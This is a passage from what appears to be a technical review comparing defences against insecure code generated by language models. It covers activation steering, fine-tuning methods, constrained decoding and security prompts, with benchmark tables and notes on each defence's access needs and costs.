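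They also compared how hints and steering change the model. For each of the five weaknesses, they measured how far hints moved the average output of the most influential security head, using only prompts where the hint had turned a flagged program into an unflagged one. The shift was about 0.13, compared with a normal variation between prompts of about 0.02. It was almost perpendicular to the security vector for all five weaknesses, with an absolute cosine below 0.02.

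This shows that a successful hint doesn't simply push that head along the security vector. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the model, since later layers could turn different changes into the same safer code. Near-right angles are also common in a space of 128 dimensions, where the cosine between two random vectors averages about 0.07 in absolute value. For certificate validation, the average came from at most three prompts, because only three unsteered programs were flagged. Right angles don't guarantee that the benefits will add up, and in three of the five combined results they didn't.

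### SCS-Code against other defences

Wendlinger and colleagues compared SCS-Code, which adds one general security vector at every token, with constrained decoding, SafeCoder and a comment emphasizing security at the start of the code. They also combined SCS-Code with each of these defences. In the table, each cell gives the percentage of CodeGuard+ programs that worked, followed by the percentage that were both working and secure:

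| Model and other defence | No defence | Other defence alone | SCS-Code alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, constrained decoding | 75.9 / 49.7 | 72.8 / 59.2 | 78.8 / 52.9 | 85.9 / 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, constrained decoding | 80.3 / 52.8 | 79.4 / 62.4 | 84.4 / 60.3 | 80.1 / 63.5 |
| CodeLlama, SafeCoder | 68.1 / 42.1 | 35.0 / 25.5 | 65.7 / 48.2 | 36.7 / 28.3 |
| Mistral, SafeCoder | 73.2 / 44.2 | 65.6 / 49.0 | 76.5 / 48.7 | 66.3 / 50.0 |
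| Llama 3.1, security comment | 75.9 / 49.7 | 66.6 / 46.2 | 78.8 / 52.9 | 71.8 / 49.2 |
| StarCoder2, security comment | 73.0 / 45.5 | 19.6 / 13.7 | 72.9 / 46.4 | 23.4 / 15.6 |

The paper's comparison lists steered Mistral at 68.1 and 42.2, lower than in its earlier results. These figures look like a copying error because they match the earlier results for unsteered CodeLlama. The table above uses the earlier result for steered Mistral, which makes SCS-Code and SafeCoder almost equal on that model.

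Constrained decoding produced more programs that were both working and secure than SCS-Code did in both models, and adding steering to it improved the results slightly. Constrained decoding had a large advantage because its rules were written for this kind of task. On CWEval, SCS-Code scored about one point higher than constrained decoding in the same two models, but that difference is within the uncertainty of the results.

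SafeCoder nearly halved the share of working CodeLlama programs. On CWEval, the share fell further, from 40.5% to 8.8%. Fine-tuning did less damage in the SecVecCoder study, where models trained with SafeCoder's method still wrote working programs for 76% to 90% of the familiar tasks. The prompt format may explain part of this difference, because SafeCoder trains models to follow instructions. Wang, Das and colleagues gave the models instructions, whereas Wendlinger and colleagues had them continue unfinished code.

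Earlier results for SVEN were just as inconsistent. SVEN lowered the security of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the study by Yu and colleagues but raised it in the SecVecCoder study. Whether steering beats a particular defence therefore depends heavily on how the researchers ran it.

The security comment was the weakest alternative to steering. StarCoder2 often followed it with only more comments, which an analyser counts as secure. This result gives little evidence about prompting an assistant that can follow instructions, and Yan and Yao's detailed hints test that better.

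Even the comment helped when a model could try several times. When CodeLlama wrote ten programs for each CWEval task, at least one was both working and secure for 51.0% of tasks with the comment, 41.7% with SCS-Code, 55.6% with both, and 38.9% with neither. When it wrote only one program, the comment lowered its score from 19.0% to 13.1%. The comment could therefore help a user who has good tests and can generate ten programs to find one that passes, but a user who needs the first program to be right would be better off without it.

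### The dispute over steering with SAE latents

DuoSteer and SCS-Code use directions from labelled pairs, so their results don't show how SAE latents compare with prompting. The best-known comparison is AxBench (2025), a benchmark in which a steered model must include a given concept while following an ordinary instruction, for example by mentioning baseball in a poem it was told to write.

A judge, GPT-4o, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

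score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model can't score well by repeating "baseball" and ignoring the request. AxBench found that prompting worked much better than steering with SAE latents and beat LoRA fine-tuning. It concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs.

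*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that AxBench used poorly labelled latents. AxBench took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag posts by topic. They looked for latents that were active on most posts with a given tag and rarely active on other posts. They then removed rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to influence the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

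Steering Gemma-2-9b-it with these latents came close to the LoRA result in several topic areas. The concept ratings, the part of the score that depends on a latent's label, came close to those for prompting. The overall scores were still lower than for prompting, so the reply is only a partial defense of SAE steering, despite the claim in its title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The improvement also has causes other than better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a steering strength for each latent, while AxBench used one strength for all. They kept only topics with a well-matched latent, and prompting also did better on these simpler topics. But when they used the original Neuronpedia labels, the latents their method selected still steered better than random ones, which supports their claim that selection matters.

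Neither side tested code security. Prompting is particularly well suited to including a topic in a piece of writing because models learn to follow such requests, but preventing a flaw is a very different task. The useful lesson for secure code is about how to select a latent. A fair test would use labelled programs to choose one, then compare steering with it to prompting with a good security hint. Jørgensen and Hansen are themselves doubtful about using SAE steering in products, calling it "an exercise in controlled damage of the subject model".

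### What each defence requires

The defences differ more clearly in what they need than in how well they work:

| Defence | Access required | Preparation | Cost during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security hints | Prompt | A list of mistakes to avoid | Longer prompt |
| Constrained decoding | Control over token choice | Rules for each task | Slower generation |
| SVEN | Weights for training, then a way to insert vectors | 803 pairs | 14–24% slower |
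| SafeCoder | Weights | More than 34,000 examples | Almost none |
| SecVecCoder | Weights | 803 pairs and two trained copies | Almost none |
| SCS-Code | Activations at one layer | 50 pairs | Almost none |
| DuoSteer | Outputs of attention heads | Hundreds of pairs and separate settings for each weakness | Two additions per selected head at most |

SCS-Code is the easiest steering method to prepare. Finding DuoSteer's heads takes a lot of computation, although Yan and Yao call the method training-free. Testing 256 heads on 100 pairs means scoring 256 × 100 × 2 = 51,200 programs, and the researchers have to repeat the search for correctness and for every new weakness.

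Avoiding fine-tuning may not save much GPU time on small models. Yan and Yao's fine-tuning took a little over one GPU-hour, and preparing SecVecCoder took between 0.7 and 1.8 GPU-hours. SafeCoder took between 7 and 17 GPU-hours. These figures are for models with at most 8 billion parameters, and training a much larger model would take far more GPU time.

Steering is easier to switch off or adjust between requests. SecVecCoder's weights affect every answer unless the provider keeps a second copy of the model or loads the changes separately. Its study measured only coding, so it doesn't show whether the weights affect other behaviour.

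### Closed frontier models

Most users can't steer a closed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, because its developer doesn't give them its activations. Without the weights, they can't apply SecVecCoder either. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, but this doesn't let customers subtract one set of weights from another. Hints, retrieved examples, repeated attempts and security reviews work through ordinary text, so anyone can use them. The developer could use any of the methods internally.

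The comparisons above used open models with at most 16 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to frontier models. A more capable model may follow a security hint without breaking the program, which would remove DuoSteer's main advantage. It may also make fewer of the simple mistakes that a small amount of steering could prevent.

A model can also review a finished program for flaws. The models in *Broken by Default* detected most of their own vulnerabilities, but a useful reviewer must also raise few false alarms. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) examines review by agents before new code is merged. Researchers could test whether steering adds anything to a good hint followed by a review by trying all combinations of the three on the same tasks. They could use a large open model, which they can both prompt and steer.
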